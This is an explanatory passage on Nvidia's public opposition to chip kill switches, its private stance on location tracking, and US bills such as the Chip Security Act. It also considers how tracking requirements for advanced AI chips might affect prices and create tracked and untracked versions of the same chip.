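Nvidia has publicly opposed built-in switches that someone other than the owner controls. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips did not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. It has been more flexible about tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

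Three days later Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three chip bills to the annual defence bill, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department make exporters track advanced AI chips sent overseas, either by location or by monitoring inventories. Another would bar sales of chips in the B300's class to China for at least 18 months. Congress has not yet passed the package, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), expects President Trump to sign almost anything in it.

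The Chip Security Act's effect on prices would depend on how the Commerce Department applied it. The draft described by Newsroom America allows inspections, statements from companies or location signals from the chips. Inspections would leave the hardware unchanged, and tracking software could work on both old and new chips. But if Nvidia built trackers only into new units, untracked units of the same model would stay in circulation, as full-rate cards did in 2021, and buyers could again choose between two versions that perform the same in nearly every task.
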